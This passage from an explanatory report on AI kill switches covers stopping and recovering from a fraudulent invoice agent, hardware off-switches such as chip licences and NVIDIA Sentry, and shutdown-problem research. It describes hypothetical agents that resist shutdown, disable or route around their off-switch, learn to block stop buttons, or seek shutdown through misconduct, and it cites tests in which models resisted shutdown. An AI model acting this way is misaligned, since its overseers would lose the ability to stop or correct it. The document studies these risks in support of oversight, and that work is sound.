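3. Save state and evidence. The company copies the agent's memory, its record of tool calls, the queue and the history of changed records to storage that the agent can't alter.
4. Compensate. For each harmful action that has already taken effect, someone carries out another action to offset it.

After the first step, a few calls may still be waiting for a reply. If the bank's reply to a payment instruction never arrives, the company doesn't know whether the money has gone. Sending the payment again might pay twice, and marking it as failed might hide a real payment. Each instruction should therefore have a unique reference number so the company can ask the bank what happened to it.

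Evidence has to be preserved before cleanup begins. Ending the process first would erase whatever existed only in its memory, and deleting the queue would destroy the list of payments that investigators need. With Tallam's design, investigators can reconstruct events from the policy engine's sealed records even if some of those records are missing.

The agent should not carry out any of these steps itself, because it is under suspicion and might repeat its original error while trying to correct it. The first step should not be delayed to keep the records tidy. An agent that is sending money to a criminal has to lose its bank access at once, even if that leaves a half-finished entry for someone to sort out.

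### Compensating for completed steps

Software engineers call the usual method for the fourth step the saga pattern. They divide a long task into steps T₁, T₂, … Tₙ and write a compensating action C for each one. If the task has to stop after step k, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse:

Cₖ, Cₖ₋₁, … C₁

For one invoice, the steps might be:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
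| T₁: Reserve €400 in the budget | C₁: Release the €400 |
| T₂: Pay the supplier | C₂: Cancel the payment or ask for the money back |
| T₃: Mark the invoice as paid | C₃: Mark the invoice as unpaid |
| T₄: Tell the supplier about the payment | C₄: Send a correction |

The reverse order matters because later steps rely on earlier ones. If the company released the €400 before the payment came back, another department could spend money that was no longer there.

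A database can often cancel an unfinished transaction without a trace, since it hides the changes from other users until the transaction is complete. A saga can't do this because each step takes effect immediately, and other people can act on it before the compensation runs.

Compensating actions can also fail partway, so they must be safe to repeat. Marking an invoice as unpaid twice has the same result as doing it once, but adding €400 back to the budget twice leaves it €400 too high. If every action has its own number, the software can avoid running the same one again.

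The invoice agent issued 24 payments, worth €9,600, to a fraudster's account during an eight-minute response. If the fault began at 9:58, the payment system's half-hourly run would have taken the first six payments to the bank at 10:00, and they would have settled within seconds. The gateway would have blocked the agent at 10:06, with the other 18 payments still in the queue for the 10:30 run.

The company has 24 minutes to put the 18 pending payments on hold. After copying the queue, it cancels them, which keeps €7,200 in its account. It can ask its bank to recover the €2,400 from the six settled payments, but the fraudster may already have moved the money. If the bank recovers nothing, the company loses that €2,400. Either way, it still owes the real suppliers for all 24 invoices. It marks the invoices as unpaid, confirms the correct account numbers, and passes them to the clerk, who needs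 72 minutes to pay them at 20 an hour.

Suppose also that a colleague has sent one of the agent's draft emails, telling a supplier that its invoice has been paid. The email can't be undone, so the compensating action is a second email, or preferably a phone call, explaining that the money has not arrived and when it will. If the supplier has already shipped another order because of the first email, the correction won't recover the goods.

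### The limits of undoing

Whether anyone can reverse an action often depends on how it is designed. The half-hour queue saved €7,200 in this example, partly by luck, since a run has about a 27% chance of falling within any given eight minutes. Averaged over all possible start times, about three of the 24 fraudulent payments would settle, whereas all 24 would have settled with instant payments. A company can create the same time to intervene elsewhere by delaying actions that are hard to reverse and putting them at the end of a task, such as sending the email about a payment only after the payment has settled. These delays make service slower.

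Perez, citing a survey of agent security, reports that many deployed agents lack rollback and similar safeguards.

The checkpoints needed for rollback also take time to save. Suppose each checkpoint takes c seconds, the agent saves one every t seconds, and it has to roll back once every M seconds on average. A rollback loses half an interval of work on average, so the share of time lost is roughly:

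c/t + t/(2M)

The lost time is smallest when t = √(2cM). If a checkpoint takes 0.2 seconds and the agent rolls back once every ten hours, the best interval is √(2 × 0.2 × 36,000) = 120 seconds, and the agent loses about 0.3% of its time. Saving after every tool call would take about 20% of its time. But the formula counts only lost time, and losing the record of a payment can do far more harm than losing two minutes of work. The invoice agent should therefore also write a short record before each payment, which adds little time at three payments a minute.

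Undoing a change is also harder when several agents work on the same data. Suppose the invoice agent enters false details in a supplier's record at 10:00, a purchasing agent uses them to place an order at 10:02, and a clerk corrects the supplier's address at 10:05. Restoring the 9:58 copy of the database would remove the false entry, but it would also erase the clerk's correction, and the order would remain. The company should instead reverse only the invoice agent's change, after checking that nobody has altered the same field since. It also needs a record of which agents read the false entry, so it can pause them and review what they did with it.

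### When the agent may start again

A Simplex system can return control to the complex controller automatically, but switching back too early can make it alternate rapidly between controllers. Switching too often can make the system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the system to stabilise under the simple controller before switching back. The minimum time between switches is called the dwell time. A less strict rule allows some quick switches if the average time between switches is long enough.

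Waiting is less informative for an agent than for a robot, which is visibly back under control once it returns to its path. An invoice agent that has lost its "pay" permission will make no bad payments, so an hour without alarms shows only that the restriction works. If a controller restored the permission after one quiet minute and the monitor needed two minutes to detect the fault again, the agent would pay the fraudster for two minutes in every three, at an average of €800 a minute.

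Before restarting the agent, the company should therefore find out how the false account number got into its records and close that route. It should also account for all 24 payments, replace any exposed credentials and confirm every record the agent changed. It should then run the agent on test invoices, including one that reproduces the original fault.

Perez surveyed 40 governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that none fully explains what an operator must preserve after a stop or when operation may resume. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in stages, after training a classifier to block the bypass that had prompted the suspension.

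The invoice agent can return in stages too. It could start by reading and drafting, then propose edits for a clerk to approve, and finally regain "pay" with a limit of one payment a minute. Each stage should last long enough to include the kind of work that caused the fault. If that work appears only in the monthly run of foreign invoices, an afternoon without errors doesn't show that the fault is fixed.

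The backlog is itself a risk. During a four-hour stop, 720 invoices would arrive and the clerk could pay 80 of them. The agent's usual limit of 15 payments in five minutes only just keeps up with new invoices, so it would never get through the other 640. Raising the limit to 20 would clear them in just under eleven hours, but if the fault returned, the agent could do a third more damage each minute. The company could instead keep the usual limit and have its staff work through the old invoices, starting with those already overdue.

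## Switches in chips and data centres

Software controls depend on the computers that run them. An intruder who took over the invoice agent's computer, or an agent that gained control of its operating system, could alter the agent program, its record of stop orders and any guard on the same machine. A gateway on another server would still work, but someone could take over that server's operating system too. Some designers therefore put part of the switch in hardware that the agent's software cannot change, such as a separate processor, the AI chip itself or the power supply.

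Hardware switches serve two purposes, and a device built for one may be useless for the other. A company may want to contain an agent on computers it owns or rents, while a regulator may want to stop chips held by a thief or an uncooperative owner.

### Cutting power and computing at a data centre

Physical control of the data centre is the most direct method. Cutting the power to a rack of servers stops them whatever software they are running, much like a category 0 stop. It also destroys any evidence held in memory and ends the work of every other customer on those servers. A service designed for reliability may restart in another building. Cutting the public electricity supply may achieve nothing, because batteries and generators take over.

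A cloud provider can be more selective by suspending one customer's account or reducing the number of AI chips it may use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes this as available now, and providers already do it routinely. It doesn't affect computers that a company owns, and a suspended customer can move to a provider in another country.

Electricity meters can show that a large computation is running, but not what it is for. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Climate simulations also draw heavy, steady power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes them for AI training. An automatic power cut triggered by the meter alone could therefore stop the wrong computation.

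### Chip licences

In a 2024 report on computing power and AI governance, Sastry, Heim and colleagues discussed a way for regulators to control chips after their sale. In such schemes, a small co-processor on the chip holds a signed digital certificate that a regulator renews at intervals. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or stops. The regulator could refuse to renew the certificates of chips smuggled into a barred country. According to Ansari, Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven".

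A chip licence gives the chip's owner temporary use of its computing power. One version from the research organisation RAND, called offline licensing, would reduce an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features under licence, but securing such a system against an owner who can physically tamper with the chip is much harder.

### The embedded off-switch, step by step

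*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Every block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data. The blocks work as dead man's switches because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

Each block works as follows:

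1. Start: when the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. Request: the block generates a nonce, a random number for a single use. The chip's owner would probably pass it to the authoriser.
3. Authorise: if the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that nonce.
4. Check: the block tests the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is genuine and matches the nonce, the block increases its allowance.
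5. Count: the block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it permits.
6. Halt: when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its operation until it receives another licence.

A chip without licences may still have power, but its calculations fail. To use it, a thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

The nonce prevents the owner from using an old licence twice. Suppose a million chips with 10,000 blocks each receive two licences per block every day for five years. The authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences. With nonces of 128 bits, the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about:

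(3.6 × 10¹³) ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵

The blocks would also take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100 chip. Ansari thinks this estimate leaves little room for protection against physical attacks. Even if the blocks tripled in size, they would need only 1.5% of the chip's transistors, although the extra protection would also take power and design time.

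Petrie doesn't specify who the authoriser should be, but mentions domestic regulators and groups of countries as possibilities. The block doesn't check who is using the chip or what it is computing.

The design would be far too slow to stop the invoice agent. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't disable legitimate chips. If the agent's model ran on chips with one day's allowance left, the agent could pay out another €1,728,000 after the authoriser stopped renewing the licence. The allowance also counts operations rather than hours, so a chip running at a tenth of its speed would take ten times as long to use it up. These delays matter less for a stolen chip, which a thief wants to use for years.

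### What exists and what is only proposed

Nobody has manufactured Petrie's design or tested it against physical attack, according to Ansari, whose taxonomy sorts 20 hardware measures into four levels of readiness. Some measures appear at more than one level because a simple version exists and a stronger one does not. The measures most relevant to stopping or limiting a system are:

| Readiness | What the level means | Examples |
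|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Suspending cloud accounts, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Engineering work remains, but no basic research | Locating chips by signal delay, limiting the size of clusters from outside the chip |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Embedded off-switches, counting computations on the chip, licences that the chip enforces |
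| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Network limits inside the chip, training that starts only when several parties sign |

The H100 chip already has some of the components a switch would need: counters for its computations, a secure start-up process and keys fixed during manufacture. But its designers intended the counters for debugging and the security features for cloud customers who share machines. Neither protects the chip from an owner who attacks it physically.

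Ansari cites an estimate that controls on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach users. A regulator would also need the cooperation of the few companies that make advanced chips. Ansari projects that this concentration will weaken between about 2032 and 2036, which leaves little time to spare. The readiness ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and secret projects may be further ahead.

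### NVIDIA's Sentry

Sentry, which NVIDIA announced on 28 September 2026, is for companies that want to contain their own agents. It runs on a BlueField-4, a processor that handles network traffic separately from the main processor where the agent runs. In NVIDIA's reference design, the BlueField-4 sits on the agent's only path to its model. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry as trustworthy even when the agent's computer is not. A companion program, OpenShell, restricts the agent in software on the main processor, and Sentry provides a second barrier if OpenShell fails.

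Sentry monitors an agent mainly through a gateway, which inspects the agent's traffic in both directions, and a tool called DOCA Argus, which examines the memory of the isolated environment where the agent runs. Argus was already part of a BlueField-4 product launched in May. According to a technical note, *vera bluefield 4 stx*, Argus reports what it finds to an outside security system, whereas the product's network tool can refuse a request itself. A company should therefore find out which alarms lead to a block and which only produce a report.

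Sentry intervenes by quarantining the agent. NVIDIA's press release claims that Sentry stops an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its software boundary. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details of what quarantine involves, and reported that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* describes quarantine as blocking access or interrupting the agent's communication.

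The speed matters only once Sentry detects a violation. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster through the payment tool it is allowed to use, it hasn't crossed any boundary. To catch this, Sentry would need a rule about account numbers or a monitor that flags the unusual payment.

The company that operates the servers writes the rules that Sentry applies to individual agents. Sentry is therefore not a remote off-switch in Petrie's sense, because Petrie's authoriser could disable a chip against its owner's wishes. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* uses the term "kill switch" in its headline, but the article calls Sentry a safety net rather than a universal off-switch.

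The separation has limits too. Hardwareluxx points out that NVIDIA supplies both the processors that run the agents and the one that monitors them, so a mistake by NVIDIA could affect both. Because the BlueField-4 is on the only path to the model, its failure could halt every agent on its server.

### How far hardware can support partial autonomy

An AI chip performs the same kind of calculation whether a system is paying a supplier or a fraudster. The payments differ in the text of the tool call and in facts about the world, such as who owns the account. Controls inside the chip can slow, cap or isolate computation, but they can't easily block payments while still letting the system read data.

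Slowing the chip reduces both useful work and harm. Suppose an expired licence cut the invoice agent's model to 1% of its speed, and the agent slowed by the same proportion. It would make a payment about every 33 minutes and pay out €720 an hour instead of €72,000. An investigator would have more time, but all the money could still go to a fraudster, and the agent would read almost no invoices.

A cap on total computation, such as Petrie's usage allowance, suits a regulator who wants to prevent a very large training run. It does little to limit the damage an agent can do, since one payment instruction takes hardly any computation, whether it moves €400 or €400,000.

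Isolation that limits the traffic between chips has a similar weakness. One proposal would allow less than one gigabyte a second outside an approved group of chips. This would hinder a training run that exchanges huge amounts of data, but it would still let an agent send instructions to a bank, which take only a few lines of text.

Software that classifies computing jobs can make somewhat finer distinctions. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when users cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who try to disguise their work. Knowing that a job is AI training also doesn't show whether the resulting model will be dangerous.

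Petrie suggests that future licences could cover only particular models or approved workloads. A regulator could then withdraw one model and leave the others running on the same chips. This would be partial control, but withdrawing the invoice agent's model would stop all its tasks, because it uses the same model for each of them. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared hardware measures with 20 controls on running AI models, and found no direct hardware substitute for eight of the controls.

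Sentry can enforce narrowing because it inspects the agent's requests. This makes it more like a gateway on protected hardware than a switch inside an AI chip. For a company, protecting the gateway this way is more useful than a licence on the chip. Cutting the power remains a last resort if the gateway fails.

### Objections and replies

Anyone who steals the authoriser's secret key can issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroys every copy of it can permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes storing the key securely, keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence. Requiring more signatures makes licences harder to forge but easier to block. If five of seven parties must sign, a thief needs five keys, but any three parties can block every licence by refusing to sign or losing their keys.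 If four must sign, a thief needs only four keys, but blocking a licence also takes four parties.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question the further danger that an AI system with harmful aims might seize an off-switch and use it against other AI systems. More signatories make this less likely but don't rule it out, particularly if they all use the same software.

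Attackers could also target the chips themselves. Ansari argues that even a government laboratory couldn't economically alter thousands of chips one by one, and considers a flaw planted during design or manufacture more serious because it could affect a whole production run. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match it. Ansari proposes the modest aim of making circumvention cost companies and criminals more than compliance, and making it hard for a government to tamper with its chips without leaving evidence.

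Abuse by the legitimate key holders is harder to prevent with engineering. A country that controlled the licences could threaten another country's hospitals and banks. Ansari contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with governments' consent and can't switch them off remotely. Requiring several governments to approve would limit what any one of them could do alone, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, and a majority could still act against a minority. Sentry largely avoids this objection because the operator sets its rules, but this also means it doesn't restrain an operator who wants to misuse an agent.

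Nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip. For chips already sold, Petrie has also proposed a licence in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, which would use existing security hardware. It would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat, because an attacker could concentrate on one component. Growth in the supply of chips would gradually reduce the share without a switch. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, chips without one would provide about 3.6% of the total after four years. That would still be enough to run many agents, because running a model takes far less computation than training it.

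Cutting off a single data centre is less effective when a model is spread over many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, in one case with sites synchronising only every 38 minutes. An off-switch embedded in the chip would have an advantage here because it works wherever the chip is. But once a developer has published a model, anyone can run a copy on hardware that has no switch, and nobody can recall the copies.

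The last difficulty is that essential services share the same hardware. Cloud providers often process requests from many customers together, so a chip that runs the invoice agent's model may also be processing a hospital's requests. A provider could reserve chips for essential services, and the authoriser could license them with a separate key. The authoriser could then stop the other chips without affecting the hospital, but the provider would have less freedom to move work between chips when some failed.

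Even reserved chips would be vulnerable to a power cut, because Petrie's blocks restart with an allowance of zero. The hospital couldn't keep spare licences, since each licence works only with a nonce the block has just generated. If the normal connection fails, Petrie suggests sending the data by satellite or carrying it on storage devices. Until the new licences arrived, the hospital would need a fallback that didn't depend on those chips.

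## Whether the AI system cooperates with being stopped

Gateways, banks and chips can stop the invoice agent whether or not it cooperates. Cooperation still matters, because any of those controls may have a gap, and an agent that works around obstacles is more likely to find it. Several researchers have tried to design agents with no reason to avoid being stopped. Perez sees real progress but no robust solution.

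### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

Suppose a program picks whichever actions make it most likely that the company pays every invoice due today. If someone stops the program at 3 p.m., some invoices will stay unpaid. Actions that make a stop less likely therefore score better, even though nobody gave the program the goal of staying on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time to reach.

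*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that this reasoning considers one goal at a time. An agent may also have the goal of doing what its operators want, and avoiding a stop would work against that. Whether it resists depends on how it weighs the two goals, and the general argument does not specify that weighting.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to show that training is likely to produce rewards that lead an agent to avoid shutdown. As Thorstad explains, their model assumes that training settles an agent's rewards only for the situations it has met. Any set of rewards that makes shutting down the best choice in a new situation can be changed by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some other state that the agent could keep returning to. The new set fits the training equally well, but an agent that values future rewards almost as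 highly as present ones will avoid shutdown. With nine such states to swap, the sets that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber the others by roughly nine to one.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these sets are equally likely, because current models apply what they have learned to new situations. A model that has learned to honour stop requests in programming will probably honour many of them in accounting. This makes resistance less likely than the theorem implies, but doesn't guarantee that the lesson will always carry over.

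### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent would do better by letting a person stop it. In the game, a robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is.

Suppose the invoice agent proposes an unusual payment. The payment is worth +10 to the company if the supplier is genuine and −10 if not, and the agent puts the chance that the supplier is genuine at 0.6. Its options are worth:

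- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring to a human who knows the supplier: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human blocks the payment only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

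The result depends on the stop carrying information. If the switch tripped at random in a fraction q of cases, as it might in a power cut, waiting would be worth 2 × (1 − q), which is less than the value of acting.

People also make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is better than acting only if the human's error rate, e, is below 0.4. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent that favours acting should defer only if e is lower than the agent's own chance of being wrong.

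| Agent's confidence that the payment is good | Deferring beats acting if the human errs in fewer than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 40% of cases |
| 90% | 10% of cases |
| 99% | 1% of cases |

An agent that is confident for bad reasons, such as a convincing forged invoice, therefore has the least incentive to ask.

An agent's incentive to cooperate also depends on the kind of error the clerk makes. The agent gains nothing by avoiding a clerk who approves everything, since the expected result is the same as acting alone, but it has a reason to bypass one who often stops genuine payments. Frequent false alarms can therefore weaken the agent's incentive to cooperate as well as the staff's patience.

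Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err less when more is at stake. The probability π that the human lets an action worth U go ahead is:

π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here β measures how erratic the human is. With β at 5, she makes the wrong choice 12% of the time when the stakes are 10 and 45% of the time when they are 1. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is:

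Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

E[π′(U)] is the average rate at which the human's approval rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty on the robot's part increases the first term, while a strong expectation that the action is good or bad tends to increase the second.

An agent that doubted everything would do little useful work, so designers can't solve the problem that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Giving the robot a strong incentive to defer reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

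A partial-autonomy kill switch changes the calculation. Suppose the human can also put the agent into a reduced mode, in which it reads and drafts but can't pay, and that this mode is worth 3 whether or not the supplier is genuine. Deferring to a human who never errs is then worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2

The agent could also enter the reduced mode by itself, which is worth 3, so deferring now has to be worth more than that. If the human picks the wrong one of the two modes with probability e, deferring is worth 7.2 − 9.4e, which exceeds 3 when e is below about 0.45. Deferring remains the better choice at slightly higher human error rates than with an on/off switch, because mistakenly restricting a good payment loses 7 instead of 10.

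### What the game leaves out

The original analysis of human error relies on convenient probability curves. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) consider these curves usually unrealistic. They solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A more damaging problem arises when the human and the robot know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may then have an incentive to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational. The paper also shows that a robot can always defer to a human who is both rational and fully informed, but few supervisors meet both conditions. Suppose the invoice agent has read a supplier's offer of a large discount for payment today. The manager hasn't seen the offer, so a large early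 payment looks suspicious and she would reasonably stop it. An agent that serves the company's interests does better by paying without asking. It could show her the offer first, but she would then depend on the agent to choose what she sees.

The game also assumes that the robot already aims at the human's benefit and knows how uncertain it is. Developers have to train it to do both. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a robot that learns what a person wants from her choices. When her judgement is imperfect, the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her preferences. A standard neural network produces a single best guess, which isn't enough.

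Developers usually collect human preferences by showing people two answers from a language model and requiring them to pick one. Someone who can't compare the answers may pick differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that these inconsistent choices will make her look irrational to the robot, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" would remove this false evidence of irrationality.

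Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

### Learning from interruptions

Agents that learn by trial and error while they work can learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose a robot earns points for stacking boxes, and a supervisor sometimes presses a stop button for safety. If the robot happens to block her way to the button, it works for longer and earns more points. It may then learn to block the button every time.

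Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied in 2016 how to prevent this. They treated an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, and asked which learning methods would end up with the same behaviour as if nobody had interfered. The answer turns on how a method estimates the value of a step. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, two common methods move their estimates towards these targets:

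- Q-learning: r + γ × (the value of the best action available in s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the value of the action actually taken in s′)

Suppose a robot can reach some boxes through an aisle where its supervisor can see it or by a detour where she can't. The aisle earns a reward of 10 if she doesn't interrupt and 0 if she does, and the detour earns 8. She stops the robot on half its trips through the aisle. If later rewards aren't discounted, the learning algorithm Q-learning values the aisle at 10, because it bases its estimate on the best available action even when the supervisor has forced a different one. Another algorithm, Sarsa, averages what actually happened and values the aisle at 5, so the robot learns to take the detour. To prevent this, engineers have to alter Sarsa so that it learns from the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

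Even Q-learning needs limits on how often people interrupt, since a robot that never completes a trip can't learn the value of completing one. How the program records an interruption also matters. If the supervisor carries the robot across the building and the program records the move as a result of the robot's last step, Q-learning too will lower its estimate of that step's value.

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, object that Orseau and Armstrong's method depends on engineers relaxing a parameter slowly enough, on a schedule they must find by experiment. They propose hiding the interruption from the robot's software. When someone presses the button, the physical robot stops and a person can steer it to safety. Meanwhile, the software receives images from a simulation of the same room and sends its commands to a simulated body, so it keeps earning reward.

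The software returns from the simulation to the real world in two steps. First, a copy that has stopped learning steers the physical robot back to its task while the original continues in the simulation. Then, once the physical robot reaches a state with the highest reward it has ever earned, the original's learned values replace the copy's. If this replacement happened earlier, the software would record a loss of reward and could learn to prevent interruptions.

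The simulation must be exactly as hard as reality, because a robot that earned less reward in the simulation would learn to avoid the stop button, and one that earned more would learn to press it. Riedl and Harrison tested the idea only in simple grid worlds, which are easy to copy exactly. The method would fail with an agent capable enough to tell the simulation from reality, and resistance from such an agent would also matter most.

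A typical invoice agent doesn't update its model after each stop, so it has less opportunity to learn from being stopped. In one of Riedl and Harrison's test cases, an agent that met interruptions only after training didn't avoid them, and earned 5,655 points a trial instead of 9,967. But the company or its supplier may later train a new version on records of the old one's work. If those records count every interrupted task as a failure, training will favour behaviour that avoids interruptions. The company or supplier can prevent this by leaving interrupted tasks out of the training data or giving them a neutral score.

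### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 whether an agent can shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise do its work well. His theorems suggest that these three requirements conflict.

Suppose the agent can leave the button alone, act to prevent a press, or act to bring one about. Its choice changes the probability x of a press. Let u be the value to the agent of what follows if nobody presses the button, and v the value if somebody does. The choice is then worth:

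(1 − x)u + xv = u − x(u − v)

Suppose an agent expects a value of u if its stop button is not pressed and v if it is. If u is greater, the agent does best by making a press as unlikely as it can. If v is greater, it does best by making a press as likely as it can. For example, suppose u is 10 and v is 4, and the probability of a press is 0.1 if the agent interferes, 0.5 if it does nothing and 0.9 if it seeks a press. The three choices are then worth 9.4, 7 and 4.6, so the agent interferes. The agent gains from influencing the button unless u and v are equal.

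Thornley's proof doesn't require numerical values. According to Thorstad, the proof assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that interfering with the button doesn't matter to it in itself. Benavoli and colleagues summarise the companion result, which is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one of the two outcomes.

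Thorstad's main objection is that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. An employee may prefer to keep working and still stop when her manager tells her to. A request to stop also gives an agent evidence that continuing could be harmful, so its estimate of u should fall. And an agent that values people's wishes cares whether it has defied a request, which contradicts the last of Thornley's assumptions.

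This objection works if the agent believes the request is well founded or cares about respecting it, and Thornley's theorem can't establish whether a given agent does. The objection is also weaker for interference before anyone has made a request. Thorstad mainly considers stopping an agent before an existential catastrophe, when the request would be emphatic and the reasons for it strong. A company stopping a doubtful payment run gives its agent much weaker evidence that it should stop.

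Thornley's own proposal is an agent that may prefer one outcome to another when both runs last equally long, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent gains nothing by delaying a shutdown. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way in grid worlds. The agents learned to choose short and long runs almost equally often, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in each.

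Thorstad argues that this measure of success hides a large loss. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers nine. An agent that chooses each equally often collects five on average, although it could have collected nine every time. It still gets a perfect score, because the measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length. An invoice agent trained this way would be as likely to finish at noon as to work until the last invoice was paid. That may matter little to the company if a controller outside the agent decides how long it runs.

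### Putting the stop order first

Benavoli and colleagues propose solving the shutdown problem by ranking obedience above everything else. If a designer instead added a bonus of 1,000 points for obeying a stop order, the agent would still have reason to disobey for a task worth 1,001 points, and raising the bonus to a million would only raise that threshold.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace the single score with an ordered pair. The first number records whether the agent obeyed and the second records the value of its work. The agent compares the first numbers and considers the second only if the first are equal:

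(1, 0) is better than (0, 1,000,000)

Philosophers say that one good has lexical priority over another when no amount of the lesser good can outweigh it. The term comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter before considering the second. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean. When two ways of working both respect this order, the agent chooses the more productive one, so it stays useful.

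The ranking causes a problem when the agent is uncertain. If it must always maximise its chance of obeying, then cutting the risk of missing an order from two in a million to one in a million takes priority over processing all of the company's invoices, and the agent might spend all day checking for messages. A designer could apply the priority only after an order has arrived, but then the agent might have a reason to keep orders from arriving.

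Benavoli and colleagues concede that an agent would also find it hard to learn such a ranking from examples of people's preferences, because any limited set of examples would also fit a very large but finite bonus. Stating the priority in words doesn't ensure that a model follows it either. Developers give a language model standing instructions, called a system prompt, that are meant to outrank a user's requests. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

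Ordinary software can apply the ranking without learning it, as the gateway does when it refuses every payment after a stop order.

### Making shutdown the main goal

Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), explores the opposite approach of giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing the work people want from it. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, had already discussed systems that seek shutdown.

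The system runs behind two barriers, with an off button between them. Engineers make the outer barrier as strong as they can, but make the inner one weak enough that a system approaching a dangerous level of ability could pass it. A less capable system can't reach the button, so it does best by working on its secondary goal, while a dangerously capable one reaches the button and shuts itself down.

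Conitzer sketches a proof that developers would never create a dangerous system under this arrangement, provided that four conditions hold:

1. Every dangerous set of abilities includes a weaker set that is enough to reach the button.
2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That system does press the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

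He considers these assumptions strong and raises many of the objections himself. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability when they design the inner barrier. After each shutdown, they may strengthen the barrier and try again, until the safeguard no longer works. A system might also take years to reach the button, and by then people could depend on it, so its sudden loss would do harm.

An AI system can also learn the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that learns to value steps towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself. Such an agent may stay on to keep collecting reward for those steps.

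For a company with a kill switch, the greatest difficulty is that an agent whose main aim is to be shut down could achieve it through misconduct. If a fraudulent payment would trip the switch, an invoice agent with that aim would have a reason to make one. This is the other half of Thornley's theorem, in which an agent that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. Conitzer's design suits a contained system with a safe button of its own better than an agent that already has access to a bank account.

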